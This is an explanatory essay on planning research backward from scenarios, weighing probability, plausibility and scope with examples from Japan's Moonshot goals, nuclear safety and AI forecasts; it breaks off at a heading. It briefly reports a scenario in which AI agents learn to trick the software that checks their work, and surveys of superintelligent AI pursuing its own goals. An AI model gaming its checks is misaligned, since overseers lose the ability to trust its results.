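# Building a research programme backward from a chosen scenario: the most probable, the most plausible or the most global future

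## What it means to start research from a scenario

A research programme is a set of projects that a funder or an institution runs toward a common end. Researchers often plan one by looking at the methods, data and open questions they already have and proposing the next step. Planners can also work backward from a scenario. They describe a future, work out what people would need to know or be able to do in it, and fund research that could provide that knowledge or ability in time. Planners in defence, climate policy, agriculture and pandemic preparedness work this way, as do some AI safety researchers.

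The European Research Council (ERC) funds research without starting from a scenario, so its judges don't need a view of what Europe will be like in 2050. It awards grants "bottom-up" and sets no priorities in advance, according to CORDIS's *EXCELLENT SCIENCE*, a page of the European Union's research information service. Scientific excellence is the only criterion. According to Imperial College London's guidance on these grants, the judges assess how ground-breaking, ambitious and feasible the project is, and whether the person leading it has the expertise to carry it out.

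The Japanese government begins with such a view. *Moonshot Goals for the Moonshot Research and Development Program*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists nine goals, eight for 2050 and one for 2040, each with nearer targets for 2030. (By June 2025 there were ten goals (Cabinet Office, 2025).) Goal 8 is a society that is safe from extreme winds and rains in 2050 because people can change the timing, range and intensity of typhoons. By 2030, researchers are to show on a computer that realistic interventions would reduce the damage, and to run experiments that check this. Once the goals are set, the government calls for project managers, puts their projects under a programme director and reviews the whole portfolio at "stage gates". Support lasts up to ten years, so the funding can cover work on the 2030 targets but ends roughly two decades before most of the goals fall due.

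A meteorologist can apply to the ERC to study how typhoons form because her own work has led her to that question, but under Goal 8 she has to explain what her study contributes to steering a typhoon.

Moonshot researchers still bring their own ideas, and the goals drew on many outside suggestions. An expert council considered almost 2,000 from the public, according to Science|Business' *Japan looks to research moonshots to solve long-term structural problems*, and Japan's Cabinet Office collected another 111 from inside the government. But Japan's Cabinet Office, MEXT and METI's *Guidelines for Operation and Evaluation of the Moonshot R&D Program* (2020) start from a future society and the problems that will arise in it, and call for bold ideas that go beyond extending conventional technology. The medical research agency AMED, which manages the 2040 goal on health, therefore asks ten project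 managers what they aim to reach by 2030 and how their research will change medical care in 2040.

### Scenario, forecast, foresight and design basis

A *scenario* describes a course of events or a future state in enough detail that someone can ask what people would need in it. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who helped to establish the method in the 1960s, used the word only for courses of events and called end states "images of the future". Practitioners now use it for both, as Goeminne and Mutombo report in *The Field of Scenarios*. A backward planner can use the end state to work out what the research has to deliver, and the course of events to work out by when and what else will have changed in the meantime. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) adds that a scenario traces back to current events, trends and policies. Without that link to the present,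 a planner has no basis for scheduling the research.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, such as "seventy per cent chance of rain tomorrow". A story in which a typhoon hits Osaka in 2040 during a power cut is a *scenario*, and a city can build an emergency drill around it without believing that it will happen. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) notes that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, but it uses the word for predictions too because many practitioners do. Keeping the words apart helps planners notice when forecasters change the probability they give to a scenario while the scenario itself stays the same.

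*Foresight* is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. A *design basis* is the scenario or set of scenarios that a funder or team builds a research programme to fit. The term comes from nuclear engineering. The historian Thomas Wellock recounts in the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* that an American safety committee founded in 1947 made reactor designers imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and show that their design could prevent or mitigate it. The engineers' design basis was always an accident, but a research programme's can equally be a future that everybody wants.

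### Three purposes of working backward

Working back from a described future to the steps that must come before it is usually called backcasting. Most people who use it start from a future they want, but people also work backward to avert a future they fear or to prepare for one they expect. The logic of working backward doesn't require the future to be a good one, and a much-used classification by van Notten and colleagues (2003) lists the direction of reasoning and the presence of values as separate characteristics of a scenario.

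The purpose makes a large difference to the research, and Japan's storms can illustrate all three. Goal 8 is a desired future. A planner who works back from it will fund studies of how large an intervention must be to shift a typhoon, how reliably anyone could predict the result and, presumably, who would have the right to try. The scenario's present probability matters little as long as the goal is within reach. A funder may choose it precisely because it will not happen without help.

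A scenario can also be a future to avoid, such as a Japan in which continued warming has made storms far worse. A planner who wants to avert it looks for the causes and for places where research could interrupt them. Moonshot Goal 4, which covers capturing carbon dioxide from the air, is an example of such research, with pilot-scale technology due by 2030. The futurist Joseph Voros calls these futures "un-preferred" in *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) and gives climate change scenarios as the example. He had remarked in The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) that this category is used less than the others. Success is hard to demonstrate because, if the bad future never arrives, the research may have prevented it or it might not have happened anyway.

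Finally, a planner can assume that storms will get worse and prepare for them. A typhoon in October 2019, the fiercest to hit Japan in fifty years according to Science|Business, exposed the need for flood-resistant infrastructure. This scenario leads to projects on embankments, drainage and warning systems. Its probability matters much more here, because the defences are largely wasted if the storms never come.

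Whether a planner can try to avert a scenario or only prepare for it depends on what the planner controls. Goeminne and Mutombo distinguish external factors, which the user of a scenario cannot influence, from internal ones, which the user can. The world's emissions are external for the engineers of one coastal city, so they can only prepare. A body that coordinates climate research for many governments can reasonably try to avert the same future.

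### How futures studies sort scenarios

The most common sorting goes by what the user wants to know. A *predictive* study concerns what will happen, an *exploratory* one what can happen, and a *normative* one how to reach a specific target. Börjeson and colleagues divide each kind into two, and Goeminne and Mutombo set out the questions behind the six resulting types:

| Kind | Type | Question |
|---|---|---|
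| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to the factors outside our control? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present system? |
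| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach it when the present system blocks the change? |

The types of scenario suit different time spans. Goeminne and Mutombo consider forecasts best for the short term, while external conditions are still fairly steady, and put the usual horizon of transforming scenarios at 25 to 50 years. Most of the Moonshot goals, which are set thirty years ahead and deliberately involve radical technology, fall within that range. Goeminne and Mutombo also warn that most actual scenarios combine types. A scenario meant to avert a future does this, because the planner first has to explore how the bad outcome could come about and then treat avoiding it as a target.

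The other way to sort futures is by how people judge them today. Voros traces this approach to work by Norman Henchey in 1978 and presents it as a cone that widens from the present. *Possible* futures might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet; Voros's example is warp drive. *Plausible* futures could happen given our current understanding of physical laws and social processes. *Probable* futures are likely to happen, usually based on current trends. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. *Preferable* futures are those people think ought to happen, and they can fall into any of these classes, since someone may prefer anything from business as usual to the outlandish.

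Voros treats all of these categories as subjective judgements made at a particular moment. He points out that the Apollo 11 Moon landing moved through most of them, from preposterous to expected, before it happened. A planner who classes a scenario as "merely possible" should therefore record the date of that judgement.

### Three criteria for choosing

A class such as "plausible" may contain thousands of futures, and a funder cannot plan for them all. The funder needs a rule for choosing one as the design basis, and there are three obvious candidates. The *most probable* scenario is the one that forecasters give the highest probability among a stated set of alternatives. The *most plausible* scenario is the one whose chain of causes informed people find most coherent and credible, whatever its probability. The *most global* scenario is the one that covers the most regions, actors, parts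 of society and kinds of risk.

The first two rules can pick different futures. Voros's cone places the probable inside the plausible, so the most probable scenario is also a plausible one, but another scenario may have a better story behind it. Voros and Börjeson and colleagues use their categories to sort scenarios and to guide how people think about them. They don't treat probability, plausibility and scope as rival rules for choosing what research to fund, so the case for each rule has to come from elsewhere.

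"Global" can mean worldwide or all-encompassing. In *How digital will the future be?*, Bugeau and Ligozat (2023) reviewed 14 studies of the future and recorded the two properties separately. Some of the studies cover every area of society but only in France, while one covers the whole world but only its digital technology. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was global in both senses, since it modelled world population, production, resource use and environmental damage as a single system. A funder who asks for "the global scenario" therefore leaves it unclear which meaning is intended.

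### What speaks for and against starting from a scenario

Starting from a scenario helps show whether research is relevant. A project manager who has to explain how her work will change medical care in 2040 may discover, before the money is spent, that it won't. A scenario also provides deadlines, which a goal like "make progress on quantum computing" lacks. To have a fault-tolerant quantum computer in 2050, the Moonshot planners want researchers to have demonstrated the effectiveness of quantum error correction by 2030, and a reviewer can check whether they have.

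A described future also reveals gaps that a researcher working on the next, faster network would have little occasion to notice. Bugeau and Ligozat found digital technology in all 35 scenarios from the 14 studies they reviewed. Only a few scenarios questioned society's relationship with that technology or dealt with the equipment and materials behind it, and none of the general studies foresaw a break with today's technologies. They therefore argue for new studies on the future of the digital sector itself.

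A large objection to this approach is that the whole programme depends on a guess. Nuclear engineers met this problem early. *Beyond design-basis accidents*, an official glossary entry, describes accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, reports that by 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer was dissatisfied with how arbitrary the choice of design-basis accidents was, and proposed analysing a whole spectrum of events with their probabilities and consequences. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the plant withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami then came over a seawall designed for smaller waves. A research programme is easier to change than a seawall, but redirecting specialists, laboratories and long experiments still takes time.

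A scenario also reflects the choices of whoever writes it. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that scenarios are "always selective and political", and a funder who describes the future to applicants has decided a good deal before any panel meets. Scenario writing is not necessarily imaginative, either. Goeminne and Mutombo cite van Notten and colleagues, who found that many exercises claiming to offer alternatives are at best marginally unconventional.

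Forward programmes also depend on a guess about the future. Bugeau and Ligozat repeat a complaint from earlier work that many computing researchers in practice assume a single likely future, one very much like the present. That assumption is also a scenario, but nobody checks it because nobody has written it down. A written scenario seems better to work from, provided someone is prepared to revise it. Starting from a scenario may not be worth the trouble for research whose use doesn't depend on any particular future, such as much of mathematics.

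The planner first chooses candidate scenarios by some criterion, then weighs whether to build the programme on one of them or spread it over several. The chosen scenario or scenarios form the design basis, from which the planner derives projects with dates. Once the projects are running, someone has to monitor signposts, which are observable events named in advance that show the design basis becoming more or less likely. That person also needs the authority to stop a project if the signposts show its design basis becoming less likely.

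## Choosing the most probable scenario

To build on the most probable scenario, a planner first fixes a date and lists the alternative scenarios for that date. These must be mutually exclusive and should together cover everything that could happen. The planner then asks informed people how likely each scenario is, combines their answers and bases the design on the scenario with the highest combined estimate.

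The argument for choosing the most probable scenario is that people use research prepared for a future only if that future arrives. Suppose a coastal city can fund only one programme, and that the programme for scenario *i* is worth *v<sub>i</sub>* if the scenario occurs and nothing otherwise. If the scenario has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the programme's expected value is *p<sub>i</sub>* × *v<sub>i</sub>*. If every programme would be equally valuable in its own scenario, the city does best by choosing the most probable one. It is a strong assumption that a programme is worthless outside its scenario, since drainage research helps a city somewhat even in mild decades. Equal value is also a strong assumption, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can be worth many times more than preparing for an ordinary decade. Some planners therefore weight scenarios by leverage as well as probability.

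### Eliciting the probabilities

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described three scenarios for AI capabilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public each divided their probability among the three scenarios. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress together, leaving 38.6% for slow progress.

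The world of 2030 may match none of these descriptions, since AI could be very good at software but very bad at loading dishwashers. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents to pick the scenario that fitted best on balance. That instruction makes the list complete, but a future far from all three scenarios still counts as one of them. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier survey by the panel, known as LEAP, which had offered experts three scenarios with the same names. It argues that even the slow scenario is extremely aggressive, so anyone who expected less progress had to choose "slow". In that scenario, household robots load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, but a commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the median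 forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. One defender of the survey, however, thought most of the abilities in the slow scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025.

The blogger titotal objects to the wording of the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. In an example adapted from titotal, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, well above her 23% probability. The team corrected its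 wording but defended the question, arguing that anyone can check a prediction about the panelists' choices in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. The blogger would ask experts for both the probability of each scenario and the percentage of the panel that will choose it.

The planner also has to combine the experts' answers. Murphy and colleagues averaged them, because averages across people still add up to 100% and medians may not. But the scenario with the highest average may be one that no expert thinks most likely. Suppose half the experts give 60% to slow progress and 40% to moderate, while the other half give 60% to rapid and 40% to moderate. Moderate progress then averages 40%, and slow and rapid progress average 30% each. Experts can disagree this widely. When LEAP's experts were asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help solve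 a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

### How detail and labels change the winner

The experts' numbers also depend on how the planner has written the alternatives. Suppose the city's scenario for 2050 assumes that typhoons get stronger, the harbour district keeps its population, the national government still pays for sea defences, insurers withdraw from the coast and the power lines still run above ground. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, so the scenario as a whole will probably not happen even though each part of it is likely.

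Assumptions in a well-made scenario often support one another, so each added assumption lowers the scenario's probability less than it would if they were independent. The planner calculates that probability by multiplying together the probability of each assumption given the ones before it. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the other four has a 95% chance given its predecessors, the scenario has a 65% chance. A scenario cannot be more probable than its least likely assumption, however well its parts fit together. Yet experiments on the "conjunction fallacy" have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one.

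In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that detailed story about the coming years of AI, describes a trade-off. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. When choosing a design basis, it makes sense to drop every detail that wouldn't change the research. The city's engineers need to know about the power lines if they are studying blackouts, but not if they are studying embankments.

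Keeping all the detail produces a great many scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a group that recommends scenario methods for AI governance, describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of the AI future with 47 possible values between them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, with an average probability of about one in 15 million. The most probable scenario may be far above that average and still too unlikely to plan on. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts about each feature and derived four scenarios from clusters in their forecasts.

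Another difficulty is that the most probable scenario depends on how the scenarios are divided. Suppose the city's experts give 50% to storms getting worse, 30% to storms staying as they are and 20% to storms getting milder. Worse storms are the most probable scenario. If a colleague then splits that scenario into storms that are worse mainly because of wind (20%), rain (15%) or surges (15%), the most probable scenario becomes storms staying as they are, at 30%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the weather.

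In real forecasts, which scenario is most probable can depend on how outcomes are grouped. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average they gave 35% to a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to a change on the scale of the rise of humans. The first category is the most probable, but the two higher-impact categories also total 35%, so a funder who combines them into "bigger than electricity" would find the two scenarios equally probable.

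Which scenario is most probable therefore depends on the partition, meaning how the future is divided into scenarios. A planner can make the partition less arbitrary by splitting scenarios only where the research would differ. If the same defences work against wind, rain and surges, the worse storms should be counted as one scenario, with a probability of 50%. If each needs its own programme and the city can afford only one, the finer partition is the right one. Preparing for unchanged storms is then the best single choice, provided the programmes would be equally valuable, although there is a 70% chance that this scenario won't occur.

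### Whether scenarios can have probabilities at all

Some planners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios. According to *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde), Shell avoided probabilities in its scenario work in the 1970s and 1980s because they presuppose an exhaustive list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Over several decades, events occur that nobody thought to list. Planners can add "something else" to the list, but no one can design research for it, and experts have little basis for estimating its probability.

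This objection weakens the probability figures more than the ranking. Experts can judge that worse storms are more likely than milder ones without knowing what else might happen. But they can't say how probable the top-ranked scenario is in absolute terms, and the most probable future may be missing from the list.

Derbyshire and colleagues also cite the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of things like the price of copper twenty years ahead. They add that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In an example they borrow, a Miss Julie considers bets on two tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match very well and expects it to be close, but she has never heard of either player in the second. She might give 50% in both cases, yet many people would bet only on the first match. Derbyshire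 and colleagues propose ranking uncertain factors by the amount of relevant evidence instead, using Keynes's concept of evidential weight. Not all scenario planners share this view, and one established method, cross-impact analysis, requires probabilities.

Climate researchers argued about the same question in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published forty scenarios of future emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious the danger is, and that users would have to make up their own if the experts didn't supply them. Arnulf Gruebler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, whereas a society has only one future,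 which depends on choices people have yet to make. They also feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for knowledge.

Schneider's point about users also applies to funders. Suppose an agency spends its whole budget on scenario A, although research for scenario B would be worth three times as much if B happened. In terms of expected value, that choice makes sense only if A is at least three times as likely as B. Splitting the money equally among the scenarios doesn't avoid the problem, because a future that the scenario writers have divided into three scenarios then gets three shares.

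The calculation shows what the agency would have to believe for its choice to be sensible. It doesn't show that anyone there believes it, and an agency may have aims other than maximising expected value. If it wants a programme that does acceptably in every scenario, it doesn't need precise probabilities, but it still has to decide which scenarios to include. Writing down rough probabilities, with a note on the evidence for each, seems better than leaving them unstated, because colleagues can then at least dispute them.

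### A test on AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts are a demanding test of the rule. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

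Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives a rough overall distribution (rough because it combines medians from separate questions). There is a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 20% between then and 2050, 20% from 2050 to 2065, 20% from 2065 to 2100, and 20% that it doesn't come this century. These five scenarios are equally probable, and a planner could make almost any of them the most probable by moving a boundary a few years.

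The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AGI much sooner. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median dates of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, and the last row below subtracts that from their January figures.

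| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his forecast to a later date, partly because the group corrected its model and then built a new one. The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, mainly because of faster progress in programming. The forecasters had thought that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

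Its August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an "automated coder" (AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers) by January 2030. A planner needs a probability that doesn't depend on that assumption. If she sees a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to miss that date, Halstead's 60% becomes 42%, and an automated coder by January 2030 becomes less likely than not.

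"Most probable" is also ambiguous when it describes a date. It can refer to the modal year, which is the single year in which an event is most likely to happen, or to the median, which is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode usually comes before the median when a forecaster allows for a long delay, because the small chances attached to distant years add up. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian* and other papers compared its old modal year with newer medians, which made the change in its views look larger than it was. A funder who plans for the most probable year is using the mode, and the event may have only a modest chance of happening in that year.

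The most common forecast in LEAP also changed. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade, comparable to credit cards, as their first choice for AI's impact by 2040. By spring 2026, they most often chose a technology of the century, although their average rating had risen by only 0.39 of a level on a ten-level scale. A funder who followed the most common choice would have had to plan for a different scenario within nine months because of a fairly small change of opinion.

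The median dates from LEAP and the AI Futures Project are still about two decades apart. Differences in definition probably explain little of this gap, since the AI Futures Project sets the higher bar for ability, though LEAP's question also requires a limit on cost and the agreement of most panelists. Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. People with different timelines can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks of AI for months without their views converging. The funder therefore has to decide which forecaster to trust before choosing the most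 probable scenario.

Agreement on when AGI will arrive might not settle the research programme either. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A funder of labour-market research could therefore predict the date of AGI correctly and still prepare for economic effects that don't occur.

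### The most probable AI disaster

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included war, deliberate misuse and a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals, with a category for everything else. The researchers disagreed a great deal, and no scenario stood out as the most likely.

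LEAP's forecasters gave a clearer ranking in May and June 2026, but for a much smaller disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking is useful for funding research on power grids, but the most likely cause of human extinction may be different.

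Experts in the same survey estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gives it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Even if slow progress were four times as likely as rapid progress, the rapid scenario would account for more of the risk, since four times 2% is 8%, which is less than 10%. A funder who built a research programme on the slow scenario because it was more probable would be preparing for the smaller part of the risk.

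## Choosing the most plausible scenario

A planner can also choose the scenario with the most credible story behind it, regardless of its probability. Suppose a colleague tells her that the city's harbour district will be empty by 2050. The claim becomes more plausible if he explains that two severe typhoons will drive insurers out, banks will then refuse mortgages on uninsurable houses, and young families will buy homes further inland.

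### What makes a scenario plausible

Writers define plausibility in different ways, but they mostly look for a causal path from the present, assumptions that fit together, and acceptance by informed people. The story of the empty harbour has a causal path because each event leads to the next. Its assumptions would conflict if the government also guaranteed every insurance policy on the coast. Its acceptance depends on whether insurers, bankers and residents find it believable.

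Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, quote a definition of a plausible theory as one that agrees with practical findings, people's own ideas and feelings, and the opinions of others. Plausibility therefore depends on the audience. The harbour story may seem far-fetched to people in a country where the state insures every home, but obvious to people who have already lost their insurance.

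*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2014) counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Many scenarios can meet that standard, and meeting it doesn't make one better than another.

People usually make a scenario plausible by arguing about it. Eidinow and Ramirez describe how one person tells a story, a second asks how it could happen, and the first revises it until both are satisfied. The two of them then take it to a third person and start again. The harbour story might not include the banks at first, and its tellers might add them when somebody asks why families would leave just because insurance is expensive.

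### How plausibility and probability became rivals

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) traces both words through the English language and the scenario literature. In Eidinow and Ramirez's summary of this history, "plausibility" meant a disposition to approve in the sixteenth century and kept its association with seeming credible. From the end of the seventeenth century, largely because of the philosopher John Locke, "probability" came to mean an inference from incomplete evidence, and in the eighteenth it became something people could calculate. Thomas Bayes then blurred the distinction by bringing subjective belief into probability. A planner who gives the empty harbour a 30% chance and another who calls it credible are both describing what they believe.

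Scenario planners separated plausibility from probability again in the twentieth century. Pierre Wack developed Shell's scenarios without probabilities. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2014), Wilson, a planner at the consultancy SRI International, gave up probabilities and adopted Wack's approach. Peter Schwartz learned the method at SRI and Shell, and founded the company Global Business Network with associates in 1988.

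The choice between "probable" and "plausible" became tied to other disagreements. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire recounts three that Ramírez and Selin identify: whether scenario work should be qualitative or quantitative, whether it should try to approximate prediction, and whether it is an art or a science. Planners who wanted numbers and predictions tended to favour probability, and their opponents favoured plausibility.

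Ramírez and Selin reject the choice between plausibility and probability. They argue that it rests on confused distinctions, has divided the field into schools and has closed off useful methods, and they want planners to combine the two in more ways. Eidinow and Ramirez add that advocates of one term often overlooked how persuasive the other could be. Millett suggests combining them by writing plausible scenarios first and attaching subjective probabilities afterwards. This seems sensible for a funder, because a credible path shows researchers what they could study and a probability helps the funder decide how much to spend on it.

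### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle worked out a detailed alternative to probability in the 1940s and 1950s. He asked how surprised people would be if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do now, rather than how strongly they believe in it. As Derbyshire explains, the scale of surprise runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for one that seems impossible.

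Suppose the city's planners use a scale from 0 to 10 and have listed three futures for the harbour district. A colleague then suggests a fourth, in which floating homes replace the lowest streets.

| Harbour district in 2050 | Probability before the suggestion | Probability after it | Surprise before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents stay behind a higher seawall | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Residents leave and warehouses replace the homes | 35% | 25% | 0 |
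| The city raises the ground and rebuilds | 25% | 20% | 0 |
| Floating homes replace the lowest streets | Not listed | 25% | 0 |

The futures are incompatible, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%. To make room for the fourth, the planners have to lower the probabilities of the first three. They don't have to change any of the surprise ratings, because nothing prevents floating homes and the seawall faces no new obstacles.

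Shackle thought that having to lower the earlier figures was a serious defect of probability. Adding a catch-all "something else" didn't solve the problem for him, because planners still have to lower other figures whenever they give a newly discovered future more than they had set aside. He also thought probability unsuited to what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. Shell, for example, could not repeatedly cut its refining capacity to see how often that worked, the way someone can toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads.

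His case against lowering the figures is not very convincing. Planners who discover a future they had overlooked learn that their list was incomplete, so they can reasonably become less confident in everything on it. People can also hold degrees of belief about events that happen only once. But the surprise scale does describe a view planners often hold, that several futures are all entirely possible and there is no good reason to rank them.

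Shackle's theory also covers the choice between actions. A funder comparing research on embankments with research on steering typhoons would proceed as follows.

1. She imagines what each programme could lead to. Embankment research might halve the flood damage, or a surge might rise above anything the engineers designed for. Steering research might prevent nearly all the damage or produce nothing.
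2. She rates how surprising each outcome would be. She gives 0 to halved damage, 3 to the extreme surge, 7 to successful steering and 0 to no result from steering.
3. She judges how much the city would gain or lose from each outcome.
4. For each programme, she picks the gain and the loss that hold her attention most, given both their size and their surprise. Shackle called these "focus outcomes". With dozens of outcomes on the list, she would ignore all the others from here on.
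5. She compares the two pairs.
6. She chooses the programme whose balance of gain against loss best suits her appetite for uncertainty.

A cautious funder would probably choose the embankments. A bolder one might accept a likely waste of money for the chance of stopping typhoons.

All four futures in the table carry zero surprise, so they tie as the most plausible, and the planner needs another criterion to choose between them. She could ask which story people find most coherent, but she may then favour the one that is told best. She could also use probability, how much research would change the outcome, or how different a scenario is from those she already has. In practice, plausibility works better for screening scenarios than for choosing among them.

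### Testing a scenario

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how a team can apply such a requirement. It presents five scenarios for advanced AI, each with two endings. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China have both launched huge national AI projects to outpace each other. The answers can be combined in 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, ways.

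The Centre for Future Generations then checked pairs and triplets of answers for consistency. For example, an American developer cannot be a year ahead of all its competitors if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These checks are much quicker than reading 512 descriptions, and a planner can do them with a spreadsheet.

The team excluded some combinations because of political judgements rather than logic. For example, it ruled out an arms race in which AI cannot yet automate AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough for national security. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might spend heavily because they expect such automation, well before anyone achieves it. A planner should therefore record which combinations she excluded as contradictory and which she excluded based on opinion,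 so that she can restore the latter if she changes her mind.

A consistent set of answers may still be unreachable from the present, so the planner also has to explain what causes each step. For the harbour, she would write down who withdraws the insurance, why they do it and roughly when. The Centre drafted its scenarios year by year and listed the assumptions behind them. In its *Plateau* scenario, AI progress slows because developers run out of high-quality data, artificial data proves costly and ineffective, AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work, and investors lose interest. A critic can dispute each of these causes separately, which is much harder with a statement like "AI progress slows".

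Finally, people outside the team should look for weaknesses in the scenario. The Centre for Future Generations asked 20 experts from academia, civil society and government to criticise its own. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so the team wrote an ending for each possibility. The reviewers were not entirely independent, because they included Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose scenario *AI 2027* the team had also consulted. The group also left out people who worked directly in the industry.

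Experts can also reject a good scenario. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside its leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre connected NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the outward-looking scenarios with ones closer to the centre's existing work. A private company has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020. The leaders knew a lot about spaceflight, but they were judging a future in which their own organisation mattered less. A planner should ask why reviewers call a scenario implausible,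 and look for reviewers who would lose nothing if it came true.

### How a convincing story misleads

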